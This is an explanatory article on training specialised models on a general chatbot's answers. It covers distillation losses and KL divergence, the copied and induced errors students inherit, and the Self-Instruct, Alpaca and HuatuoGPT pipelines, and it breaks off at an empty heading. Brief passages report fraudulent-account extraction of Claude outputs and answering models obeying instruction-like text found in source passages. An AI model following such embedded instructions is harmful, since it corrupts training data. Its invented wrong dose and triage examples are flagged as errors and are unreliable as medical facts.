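# Training specialised models on a general chatbot's answers: what they gain and which errors they inherit

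## Teachers, students and three ways a trained model comes to be wrong

Developers who want a language model for one field, such as medicine, finance or support for a single product, often put questions to a strong general chatbot and fine-tune a smaller model on the answers, instead of collecting examples from people who work in that field. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples. The chatbot is the teacher, the smaller model is the student, and the result is a domain model. Training a student to reproduce a teacher's behaviour is called distillation, and it is older than chatbots. In 2015 Hinton and colleagues trained students to match a teacher's probabilities, and in 2016 Kim and Rush trained them on text the teacher had written. Fine-tuning on a chatbot's answers to instructions grew out of Self-Instruct, a 2022 method in which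 a model wrote its own training data.

Developers usually train on a chatbot's answers because expert-written ones are slow and expensive to collect, and a narrow speciality may have very few. A chatbot's answers are cheap, and a developer may not need many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Small student models also have lower running costs, are easier to update, and can run on one's own machines where privacy or security requires it, according to Kevin Lu in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines.

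The saving depends on what one counts. In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) measured the electricity used by the whole process, including the teacher's share. Training a one-billion-parameter student on a larger model's answers took 16.65 kWh, against 7.00 kWh for training on the answers already in the dataset, and quality barely differed. At seven billion parameters, training on the larger model's answers used more energy and produced a worse student. But developers in narrow fields tend to lack a dataset that already contains good answers, and reusing the teacher's answers for several students reduces the energy used per student.

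### What a student learns from a written answer

The base model is the student before the training in question. Often it has only learned to continue text. In an example from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, such a model may follow a question about the capital of France with the same question about Germany and Italy. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good responses, gets it to answer "Paris".

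The training objective is simple. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a question $x$ and a teacher's answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_s$, the supervised loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{s} \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p_S$ is the student's probability and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. Training lowers this number, and the only way to lower it is to raise the probability of the tokens in the teacher's answer. Developers usually leave the question's own tokens out of the sum, so the student learns to write answers and not questions.

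Suppose the question is how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day, and the teacher's answer is "A healthy adult should take no more than 4 grams in 24 hours." After "more than", the student gives "4" a probability of 0.2, so that token adds $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61, to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the token adds only 0.22. Training does the same for every other token in the answer, and pushes hardest on the ones the student was least likely to write. If the teacher had written "8", training would have raised the probability of "8" in the same way, because the loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is true.

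### Training on the teacher's probabilities

A written answer preserves little of what the teacher computed. Before producing "4", the teacher may have assigned probabilities of 0.60 to "4", 0.39 to "3" and 0.01 to "8", but the student is trained only on "4". A developer can estimate these probabilities by sampling the same question many times. A dataset with one answer per question doesn't show that "3" was also likely.

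A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them directly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this white-box distillation. A company's chatbot normally gives the developer only text. This is the black-box case, and distillation then reduces to training with the supervised loss above.

Matching probabilities requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives different results depending on which model comes first. Forward KL weights each possible token $a$ by the teacher's probability $p_T$, so the student pays heavily for neglecting anything the teacher finds likely:

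$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_a p_T(a) \log \frac{p_T(a)}{p_S(a)}$$

Reverse KL weights by the student's probability, so the student pays for putting probability on tokens the teacher finds unlikely:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_a p_S(a) \log \frac{p_S(a)}{p_T(a)}$$

Two invented students of the paracetamol teacher show how much this matters.

| | "4" | "3" | "8" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
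|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | | |
| Narrow student | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Spread-out student | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Forward KL favours the spread-out student, which would recommend an overdose three times in ten. Reverse KL favours the narrow student, which gives almost no probability to the teacher's second candidate and appears much more confident than the teacher. The supervised loss is a form of forward KL. Song and Zheng (2026) show in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that cross-entropy against the teacher's full distribution equals forward KL plus a term the student cannot change.

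In off-policy distillation the student trains on text the teacher wrote, while in on-policy distillation it trains on its own text, using the teacher's probabilities as corrections. Lu compares off-policy training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. A student that has seen only the teacher's text has no practice in continuing from its own mistakes, so one mistake can lead to the next. Song and Zheng note that, in the worst case, an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step can lead to a total error of order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps.

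On-policy correction still measures whether the student agrees with the teacher, not whether it is right. Thinking Machines gives the example of a small student model answering a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treats the question as arithmetic. The larger teacher's probabilities penalise the words that begin the wrong turns but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the working before it. On-policy distillation is also a poor way to teach new facts, at least in the common version that scores only the tokens the student writes. The student gets little direct correction on tokens it almost never writes, and in an unfamiliar field the right token may be one of them.

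On-policy training is usually paired with reverse KL, but the two are separate choices. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) tested forward and reverse KL on both the teacher's text and the student's. With either text, forward KL made the student's output more varied and reverse KL made it less varied. Switching the divergence had two to three times as much effect on variety as switching from the teacher's text to the student's.

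### How common distillation is in 2026

Some form of distillation is common among the large models of 2026. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article from July, finds it in the recipes of DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Nemotron 3 Ultra and others. The new pattern is to train several specialists from one base, say for mathematics and for code, and then merge them into a single student by on-policy distillation. Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (2026), trace this pattern to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash in January. Since then, the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) has described merging twelve specialists, *Motif 3* (2026) seven, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) two. But Lambert and Timbers found no mention of the method for Kimi K2.5, and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 combines its specialists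 by fine-tuning on text those specialists generated.

These teachers belong to the same lab as the student and are often the same size. Fine-tuning a small model on ChatGPT's answers is also called distillation, but there the teacher is a larger model owned by another firm. This is also common practice for openly available models, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book). *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand from technical reports of 2023 to 2025, and found that closed models were involved in every family except Mistral 7B. The count includes models that filtered data or graded answers, so it overstates how many students were trained on a closed model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts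 to draw over 16 million exchanges from Claude, though it calls distillation in general a legitimate method that labs routinely apply to their own models.

Training on another model's answers probably matters less for the best general models than it once did. Nathan Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that these answers account for a shrinking share of final performance as labs put more into reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. He expects them to help most when a model moves into a new domain, which is what building a medical or legal model involves. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

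### Style and content

Response style covers length, layout, tone, caution and expressed confidence. It is separate from whether the content is true, though a reader easily takes one for the other. Here is a fuller answer to the paracetamol question:

> Good question. A healthy adult should take no more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours, spread over several doses. Going over this limit can damage the liver. Many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, so check the label, and ask a pharmacist if you are unsure.

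A second answer could be identical except that it gives the limit as 8 grams, double the safe maximum. It would be just as courteous and careful about cold remedies, so a reader who did not already know the limit would have no reason to prefer the first answer.

The two answers share 46 of their 47 words. The supervised loss is a sum over all tokens, so a student can greatly reduce it by learning the opening, the warning and the advice about pharmacists before it gets the dose right. Those parts also recur across answers, while the student has to learn each dose separately. Style may well therefore pass to the student more easily than knowledge.

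### Three sources of error

A copied error is a mistake the student makes because the teacher makes it. For example, the teacher wrongly writes "8 grams", training raises the probability of "8", and the student repeats it. Nobody has to intend the copying. Hong and colleagues, citing Claude 4's technical report, recount that Anthropic had unknowingly collected text written by Claude 3 from the web, and that an early version of Claude 4 trained on it repeated the older model's hallucinations. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on.

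Induced errors are mistakes that the teacher does not make but that training on its answers causes in the student. Checking the teacher's answers would catch copied errors but not induced ones. One kind of induced error is unfounded assertion. Suppose the teacher correctly gives the dose of a rarely prescribed drug that the student's earlier training did not cover. Training on that answer still raises the probability that the student gives to the figure, and the student may memorise it. Over thousands of such examples, the student may also learn to answer questions about doses with a number, even for drugs it has no information about. This can happen even if every answer in the training set is true.

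The other kind of induced error is the loss of an ability the base model had. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model already trained as an assistant, on the company's internal documents. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. With 30% chat data mixed in, the instruction-following score fell only to 79%, and on-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher brought it back to 83%. The documents were not a chatbot's answers, so these figures show what fine-tuning in general can do. In an experiment closer to training on a chatbot's answers, the company fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers the model itself had written, and instruction-following still got worse at any practical learning rate (the size of each training step). The text can hardly have been too hard or unfamiliar for the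 model that wrote it. Lu's tentative explanation is that every finite batch of samples differs a little from the model's full distribution, and that these differences add up over successive batches.

An evaluator needs the base model's answer to a question as well as the teacher's to tell the three apart. If the base model was right and the student now gives the teacher's wrong answer, copying is the likely cause. If the base model and the teacher were both right and the student is now wrong, the student has lost knowledge or a skill that the base model had. If the teacher was right, the base model declined to answer or was clearly unsure, and the student is now confidently wrong, training has probably taught it to answer confidently without the necessary knowledge. Some errors fit none of these types because the base model already made them and training did not correct them. The student's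 overall accuracy does not distinguish these cases, and it can rise while any of the three errors becomes more common.

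## Self-Instruct and Alpaca: instruction data written by a model

Until late 2022, instruction tuning depended mostly on people, who had to think up each task and know how to solve it. The public collections of tasks leaned towards standard research exercises, such as sorting sentences into categories. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, which had only learned to continue text, to write both the tasks and the answers. They then fine-tuned the same model on them.

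### One instruction through the algorithm

A task in this method is an instruction with one or more instances, each consisting of an input and its output. The input can be empty, since an instruction such as "write an essay about school safety" needs nothing more. The researchers and their labmates wrote the initial pool of 175 seed tasks, with one instance each.

GPT-3 was bad at obeying requests, but it could continue a list. So a program draws eight instructions from the pool: six that people wrote and two that GPT-3 wrote in earlier rounds, which add variety. It numbers them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks:" and ends the prompt at "Task 9:". GPT-3 carries on from there, as far as Task 15 at most. Suppose one of its new tasks is this invented one:

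> Given a list of symptoms, decide whether the patient needs urgent care.

The program then uses GPT-3 to check whether the new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small fixed set of possible answers. The prompt contains 12 instructions marked as classification tasks and 19 marked as other tasks, followed by the new one. Here GPT-3 should answer yes, because the only possible answers are "urgent" and "not urgent".

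The check matters because the two kinds of task get their instances in opposite orders. For most tasks GPT-3 writes the input first and then the output. When the researchers tried this on classification tasks, the inputs tended to fall under one label. For a task about spotting grammar errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences. For classification tasks, therefore, GPT-3 writes the label first and then an input to fit it. For the symptoms task it might produce these two instances:

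| Label, written first | Symptoms, written to fit the label |
|---|---|
| Urgent | Crushing chest pain, sweating, pain in the left arm |
| Not urgent | Sudden severe headache, stiff neck, fever |

The second instance is dangerously wrong, since those symptoms can mean meningitis.

Filtering comes next. An instruction enters the pool only if it differs enough from every instruction already there, and the measure of similarity is ROUGE-L. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest run of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For texts $a$ and $b$ of $|a|$ and $|b|$ words, the usual form of the score is

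$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\text{LCS}(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}$$

Suppose the pool already contains "Given a customer email, decide whether the complaint is urgent." That instruction has 10 words and the new one has 12. They share "given", "a", "decide", "whether", "the" and "urgent" in that order, so the score is 2 × 6 / 22, or 0.55. This is below the limit of 0.7, so the new instruction passes.

Once this instruction is in the pool, the program rejects near-copies of it. A later instruction that ended in "needs emergency care" would share 11 of its 12 words and score 22/24, or 0.92, so the program would reject it. It would also reject one ending in "needs palliative care", which has the same score but asks a different medical question. "Does someone with these symptoms have to see a doctor today?" asks almost the same thing as the original but would pass with a score of 0.09, because ROUGE-L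 compares wording rather than meaning.

The other filters are just as mechanical. They drop instructions that mention images or graphs, instructions that are too long or too short, duplicate instances, outputs that only repeat the input, and instances that give different outputs for the same input. The headache example passes all of them because nothing in the pipeline tests whether an answer is true.

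Self-Instruct joins each instruction and its input into a prompt, using a variety of layouts, and fine-tunes GPT-3 with a supervised loss on the output alone. When generating the data, GPT-3 wrote the label "not urgent" before the symptoms, but in training it receives the symptoms as input and learns to produce the label. Generating the dataset cost about $600, and fine-tuning on it cost $338.

### How much of the data was wrong

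The pipeline produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. Of the instructions, 11,584 were classification tasks. Answers were short, at 18.9 words on average.

To check quality, one of the researchers examined 200 randomly chosen instructions with one instance each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, and the input suited the instruction in 79%. The output was a correct and acceptable response in only 58%, and all three parts were valid in 54%.

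If the sample is representative, about 38,000 of the 82,439 instances have at least one faulty part, and about 35,000 have an unacceptable output. The sample has only 200 cases, so from sampling error alone the first number could be from about 32,000 to 44,000. Both estimates also depend on one person's judgement, and the sample underweights instructions with several instances because it includes only one instance per instruction.

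Some of the faults are nonsense that would mislead nobody, such as the instruction "The house on fire! go!" or the Python code given in reply to "What is your salary?" But one output, a fluent and orderly explanation of how to buy a car anonymously with bitcoin, has the seller sign the buyer's payment with the seller's own key. That cannot work, because only the buyer's key can release the buyer's coins. Errors like this matter most in a domain model, because a reader has to know the subject to notice them.

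### Why training on it still helped

Wang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks. The test set has 119 tasks with 100 instances each, and the prompts included the task's definition but no worked examples. The score, from 0 to 100, is again ROUGE-L, this time comparing the model's answer with a reference answer. InstructGPT-001 in the table is OpenAI's instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, trained on private user data and human-written answers.

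| Model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 without instruction tuning | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0's data, a public collection | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 tuned on its own Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions' training tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 tuned on its own data and those training tasks | 51.6 |

Data in which nearly half the examples have something wrong could still produce a gain of 33 points because the untuned model was doing so badly. It mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop after answering, which greatly lowers a ROUGE-L score. If the reference answer is the single word "urgent" and a model writes "urgent" followed by 19 more words, the score is 2 × 1 / 21, or about 10 out of 100, even though the answer is right. A model can therefore raise its score a great deal by learning to answer briefly and stop, without learning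 any new facts.

Wrong examples can teach a model how an answer should look and where it should end as well as right ones can. Wang and colleagues note that most of the faulty outputs were still in the correct format or partly correct. The supervised loss is summed over all the examples, so training consistently reinforces the format that nearly all of them share, while their errors vary widely. An example that labels a case of suspected meningitis "not urgent" still teaches the model to give one of two labels and then stop.

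The effect of dataset size fits this explanation. The gains levelled off after a few hundred instructions on Super-NaturalInstructions, and had almost levelled off by 16,000 on a more varied set of everyday requests. A model gaining knowledge from the answers would probably have kept improving for longer.

Self-Instruct trained GPT-3 on data that GPT-3 had generated, so the errors in the data were its own. Training on them introduced few errors from outside the model, though it may have reinforced some existing ones. Because the teacher and student were the same model, nobody can distinguish an error copied from the data from one the base model already made.

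The everyday requests were 252 new instructions that some of the researchers wrote for uses such as email, social media and programming. Two of those researchers graded the answers from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid) without knowing which model had written which. If A and B both count as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model came within 5% of InstructGPT-001 and did much better than GPT-3 tuned on either public collection. The graders agreed fairly closely on what was acceptable (Cohen's $\kappa$, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.75). But the grades also depended on format, since the description of grade C gives the example of an answer that starts out valid and then runs on into irrelevant text.

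The researchers suspected that most of the gains would go to kinds of task that are common in GPT-3's original training text, and that unusual instructions would benefit less. They did not test this guess, but it is discouraging for anyone building a model for a narrow speciality.

Self-Instruct also tested the effect of better answers. It kept every instruction and input but had InstructGPT-003, the best general model then available, rewrite all the outputs. GPT-3 fine-tuned on the rewritten data did 10% better in the human evaluation than GPT-3 fine-tuned on its own answers. Since only the answers had changed, their quality evidently mattered. It is harder to tell which improvement helped, because InstructGPT-003's answers may have been clearer or fuller as well as more often correct. Rewriting the outputs also left in place the 21% of inputs that did not suit their instructions.

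### Alpaca: the same method with a different teacher

Less than three months after Self-Instruct, a Stanford group based its whole method on that side experiment. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used the same 175 seed tasks but had text-davinci-003, another name for InstructGPT-003, write the instructions as well as the answers. The group then fine-tuned a different and much smaller model, Meta's LLaMA 7B.

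The Stanford team also simplified the pipeline, according to its notes on the code. It wrote a new prompt with explicit requirements, which makes sense for a teacher model that can follow instructions, and used it to generate 20 instructions at once. It dropped the classification check and generated only one instance for each instruction.

| | Self-Instruct | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | GPT-3 | text-davinci-003 |
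| Student | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters |
| Examples | 82,439 | 52,002 |
| Cost of the data | about $600 | under $500 |
| Cost of fine-tuning | $338 | under $100 |

Five student members of the team compared Alpaca's answers with the teacher's on Wang and colleagues' everyday requests, without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the teacher's 89 times. The result surprised the team, who acknowledged that their evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity. The comparison measured which answers five readers liked better, and much of the set consists of writing tasks, where good phrasing strongly influences that preference.

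Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which Taori and colleagues attributed to the short answers of Alpaca's teacher, text-davinci-003. The faults they list are hallucination, toxicity and stereotypes, and hallucination seemed common even compared with the teacher. Asked for the capital of Tanzania, Alpaca named Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city, which Dodoma replaced as capital in 1974. Alpaca may have copied this error from text-davinci-003, fine-tuning may have induced it, or LLaMA may already have had it. Taori and colleagues don't give text-davinci-003's answer or LLaMA's, so there is no way to know.

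The training data contained false answers for a student to copy. *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned*, which describes a corrected version of the data, lists invented content as one of the problems in the original. One example asks for a summary of an article but supplies only a link to the BBC's website. The teacher could not open the link and wrote a summary anyway, starting with "recent protests". A student trained on this example learns to summarise articles it has not seen. The data sheet for the original set, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues' *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, also notes that some of the instructions may have no good answer.

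In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the problem by having ChatGPT grade all 52,002 examples for accuracy on a scale of 0 to 5. Only 9,229 reached the strict threshold of 4.5, but about 39,000 scored at least 4, so most of the rejected examples fell just short. ChatGPT's grades are also fallible, and it may well give a high grade to a fluent but false answer.

Still, the 9,229 examples, less than a fifth of the full set, made a better assistant than the full set did. GPT-4, acting as judge, favoured the model trained on them for all four sets of test requests. Human judges preferred it to Alpaca in 63 of 160 comparisons and Alpaca in 33, with 64 ties. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower after training on the selected examples (38.8) than after training on everything (40.9). Training on a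 random sample of the same size gave a score of 36.9, so the grades were of some use there too.

With Self-Instruct, the false answers in the data were GPT-3's own. From Alpaca onwards, they came from a different model, so LLaMA could pick up mistakes that it would not have made by itself. It was also trained on correct answers to questions it lacked the knowledge to answer, which can teach a model to make claims it has no basis for.

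Alpaca was cheap enough to make that many others adopted its recipe, including for the medical model HuatuoGPT. Later researchers gave its prompts to other teacher models. Stanford allowed only academic use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

### Better questions, from 2023 to 2026

Alpaca has since changed how people remember Self-Instruct. An October 2026 overview by van Duijn and colleagues describes Self-Instruct as tuning smaller open models on data from a stronger proprietary model, which is what Stanford did with Alpaca, not what the original paper did. The overview also reports that synthetic data has grown from a niche supplement into a core part of training. Most later work still uses machine-written instructions but changes where the answers come from or how the questions are chosen.

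One way to avoid a chatbot's false answers is to start from text that people wrote. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA to read a passage from the web and guess what instruction it would answer. This gave 502,133 pairs of instruction and answer, and any factual mistakes in them came from the people who wrote the pages. Training on the unsorted pairs did not improve instruction-following, however many the researchers used. When the model graded the pairs and the researchers trained it on only the best 41,821, performance rose steadily with the amount of data. Web pages are not written as answers, so a poor match between instruction and text may have done as much harm as false content.

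A model can also check its own work. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), a method developed at Meta, has the model analyse two seed questions, plan a new one, then write and solve it. The model later answers the same question several times from scratch, and the program discards the question if the most common answer differs from the original one. Models trained on the remaining questions did better on mathematics and science tests than models trained on ordinary Self-Instruct data.

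This kind of agreement check catches occasional mistakes, but a model that has learned that the paracetamol limit is 8 grams will repeat that error every time. The check also requires short answers that software can compare. For open-ended requests, which would include most medical advice, Yu and colleagues generate several responses, score each with a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer), and judge the question by its lowest score. The selection then depends again on how good an answer appears.

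Developers who have documents can have one model write questions about a passage and another answer them from the same passage. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) reports that if the passage contains text that reads like an instruction, such as a block of company policy or a standard refusal, the answering model tends to follow it, and the student then trains on the result. Removing such text beforehand prevents much of the damage. The pipeline in *KARL* (2026), which trains a model to search documents, also filters questions by difficulty. Several copies of the model attempt each question, and the pipeline drops questions that nearly all or almost none of the copies solve.

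Plain Self-Instruct now does little for general models, which already follow instructions. They no longer have the problems with format that made the 33-point gain of 2022 possible. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Self-Instruct as a baseline on Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, with a stronger model checking the answers. The average over four reasoning tests rose from 71.1 to 71.5, compared with 71.9 for human-written data and 72.9 for the paper's own method.

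Their other finding matters more for specialised models. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on accumulated synthetic data, its estimated mastery rose for some skills that were already strong, such as sums about money, and fell for weak ones such as algebra. They suggest that a model without guidance writes too many questions of the kinds it already handles well. Their method therefore uses the model's failures to identify the skills it lacks, then requests questions on those. A medical model writing its own training questions might similarly produce many about colds and very few about rare metabolic disorders, though they did not test medicine.

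On-policy distillation needs very few questions and no written answers. In *Data-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the teacher wrote 64 mathematics questions from a short description of the topic, with no seed tasks. Students trained on these questions averaged 56.6% on six mathematics tests, against 56.4% for students trained on about 17,000 real questions. With a larger teacher and a different student, the figures were 49.2% and 47.4%. The researchers checked the questions only for format and duplicates.

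Part of their explanation is that one question, answered thousands of times, leads the student into many different situations where the teacher can correct it. The other part is that the student picks up general habits of reasoning. Programming questions alone produced more than 90% of the improvement in mathematics that mathematics questions did. Neither part applies well to drug doses, because a student learns very little about the dose of a 65th drug from practising on 64 others.

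The newest generators are themselves trained to write useful questions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Distill*, start with a copy of the student and train it by reinforcement learning. For each question it writes, the original student produces an answer and the teacher's probabilities give every token $t$ in that answer a score, roughly

$$s_t = \min\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\,1\right)\omega_t$$

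Here $\delta_t$ is the forward KL divergence between teacher and student over their most likely tokens, and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed scale. The second factor, $\omega_t$, is the probability that the teacher gives to the tokens the student ranks highest. The reward is calculated without using correct answers. It is high when the two models' predictions differ but the teacher still gives high probability to the student's top-ranked tokens. Penalties discourage questions that lead to very long answers or resemble others in the batch.

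In one of their experiments, a student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 25.7% on six mathematics tests before distillation. After distillation, it averaged 41.1% with questions from an untrained copy of itself, 43.0% with real questions and 46.2% with questions from the trained generator. The teacher scored 48.4%. In a comparison on programming, the trained student wrote more useful questions overall than either the untrained student or the untrained teacher, even though the teacher was the stronger model. Repeating the whole procedure added little. The programming average rose from 29.0% to 40.5% in the first round and reached only 41.0% by the third.

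In medicine, the factor $\omega_t$ would train the question generator to avoid gaps in the student's knowledge. Suppose the student gives substantial probability to both "4" and "8" grams of paracetamol, and more to "8", while the teacher strongly favours "4". The disagreement is large and $\omega_t$ is close to 1, so the question gets a high reward. If the question is instead about a rarely prescribed drug and the teacher's figure is not among the student's candidates, $\omega_t$ and the reward are both close to 0, however useful the fact would be to the student. Sun and colleagues tested mathematics, programming and simulated customer service, where this may not matter much.

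## HuatuoGPT: ChatGPT's answers combined with doctors' answers

In the spring of 2023, the obvious way to build a medical assistant cheaply was to follow Alpaca's method, using medical questions and training a model on ChatGPT's answers. In *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that ChatGPT's answers alone were poor training data for medicine and that answers from practising doctors could supply what was missing. They trained a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters on both kinds of answer and named it after Hua Tuo, a renowned Chinese physician. In December they published a revised paper, *HuatuoGPT, Towards Taming Language Models To Be a Doctor* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), with a 13-billion-parameter model and new measurements, some of which do not support what the first paper had concluded from examples.

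### One stomach ache, two replies

Both papers open with a user who writes only "I have a stomachache". ChatGPT replies that it is sorry, that there are many possible causes, and that a language model cannot give a diagnosis. It then suggests remedies such as rest, a hot-water bottle and over-the-counter medicine, and advises seeing a doctor if the pain gets worse.

The doctor in the example replies by asking where the pain is, how bad it is, and how long it has lasted. The patient says it is in the lower abdomen, is fairly mild, and began the night before. The doctor then asks about other symptoms and last night's meal, and the patient reports vomiting and having eaten crayfish. The doctor concludes that acute gastroenteritis is very likely.

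The dialogue is better read as an illustration than as a transcript. In the May version the doctor blames snail noodles, which the patient never mentioned, and the December version replaces the noodles with crayfish. The diagnosis is also less certain than it sounds, since lower abdominal pain with vomiting can mean appendicitis and the doctor never asks which side hurts. ChatGPT's list doesn't commit to a diagnosis, so it is hard to get wrong. A student model that learns to diagnose will be more useful but will have more chances to be wrong.

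Zhang and colleagues found ChatGPT's answers patient, full and well laid out, but they wanted a model that would ask patients questions and diagnose them. They also thought ChatGPT inaccurate, though their example isn't medical: it explained a Chinese phrase for the right triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 as a way of tuning a zither. Doctors did both, asking questions and making diagnoses, but they were short of time and wrote tersely, informally and sometimes incoherently. In a preliminary study, a model trained only on doctors' replies wrote the same way and was bad at following varied instructions. Much of this is response style, but asking questions also determines what information the model has about the patient when it gives advice.

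### How the four data sets were made

| | From ChatGPT | From doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Single instructions and answers | 61,400 | 69,768 |
| Conversations | 68,888 | 25,986 |

Data from doctors makes up 42% of these 226,042 items. The researchers also added general Chinese instruction data and a public collection of users' chats with ChatGPT so that the model could still talk about other things.

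The researchers used the Self-Instruct loop to generate the 61,400 instructions. ChatGPT wrote 20 tasks at a time, each with a role such as "respiratory physician", an instruction and an input. It then answered each task as an experienced member of that profession. The researchers prompted it to use a gentle tone, answer fully and ask the patient questions where information was missing, so they were already trying to change how ChatGPT usually answers.

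Two copies of ChatGPT produced the 68,888 conversations. One played the patient and received a real case description, with instructions to start simply and to say goodbye when the consultation seemed finished. The other played the doctor, and its prompt contained the real doctor's final diagnosis but not the case description.

This arrangement steers the conversation towards a diagnosis that a person made, so the copy playing the doctor does not have to work it out. In one of the paper's samples, the patient reports three days of fever and then a rash, and the first reply suggests roseola, a disease of small children, without asking the patient's age. The suggestion may well be right, since the diagnosis came from a real case. But the student model trains on the conversation without the hidden diagnosis, so it may learn to name a disease before it has the evidence. That would be an induced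 error of the unfounded kind, even if the diagnosis in the conversation was correct.

The doctors' answers came from two public collections, Huatuo-26M for single questions and MedDialog for conversations. A language model rewrote every item to make it fuller and kinder before the student was trained on it. For conversations, the model was prompted to add information without changing the diagnosis. For single questions, it was prompted to write a more detailed answer using the doctor's reply as a reference. A longer answer usually needs more facts, and the extra facts could only come from the language model.

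The doctors' original answers also contained errors. In one sample, a person with diabetes and high blood pressure asks what to take. The doctor recommends enalapril and metformin, then adds that, according to recent research, metformin prevents cancer and prolongs life, though neither effect was established. A model trained on expert data can therefore inherit errors from doctors too.

### Rewarding agreement with a doctor

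Supervised fine-tuning on the mixture produces a model that can write like ChatGPT or like a doctor, but the loss contains no signal for when to use each style. Zhang and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning as a second stage.

The fine-tuned model writes several answers to a question from the real data. ChatGPT then receives the question, the earlier conversation, the doctor's reply as the "standard answer", and two of the model's answers. It marks each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, conciseness and similarity to the standard answer. In the December version, it marks every pair twice, swapping their order the second time, and the researchers keep only consistent verdicts. These marks train a reward model, which can then score an answer without a doctor's reply to compare it with.

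The student then practises on further questions and receives the reward

$$r = r_{RM} - \lambda_{KL}\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r_{RM}$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the student as it now stands and $\pi_0$ is the student at the end of the first stage. The second term is a reverse KL divergence that measures how far the student has moved from its earlier self. The weight $\lambda_{KL}$ was 0.05 in the May version and started at 0.1 in the December one.

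A simple estimate of the divergence for a single answer is the natural logarithm of the answer's probability after training divided by its probability before. Suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a reply that asks about fever, and training has made that reply 50 times as likely as before. The penalty is 0.05 × ln 50, or about 0.20, which leaves a reward of 0.80. Without the penalty, a student can learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

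The doctor's reply gives this stage an outside check on content, which Alpaca's training never had, but the check is narrow. If the doctor only wrote "take paracetamol", the reply can't expose a wrong dose in the student's answer, and ChatGPT has to detect the mistake without its help. If the student learned in the first stage that the limit is 8 grams, the penalty also makes it harder to correct that to 4, because it discourages every change. A student that suggests a different but equally reasonable diagnosis also gets a lower score because its answer differs from the doctor's.

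### Where the questions came from

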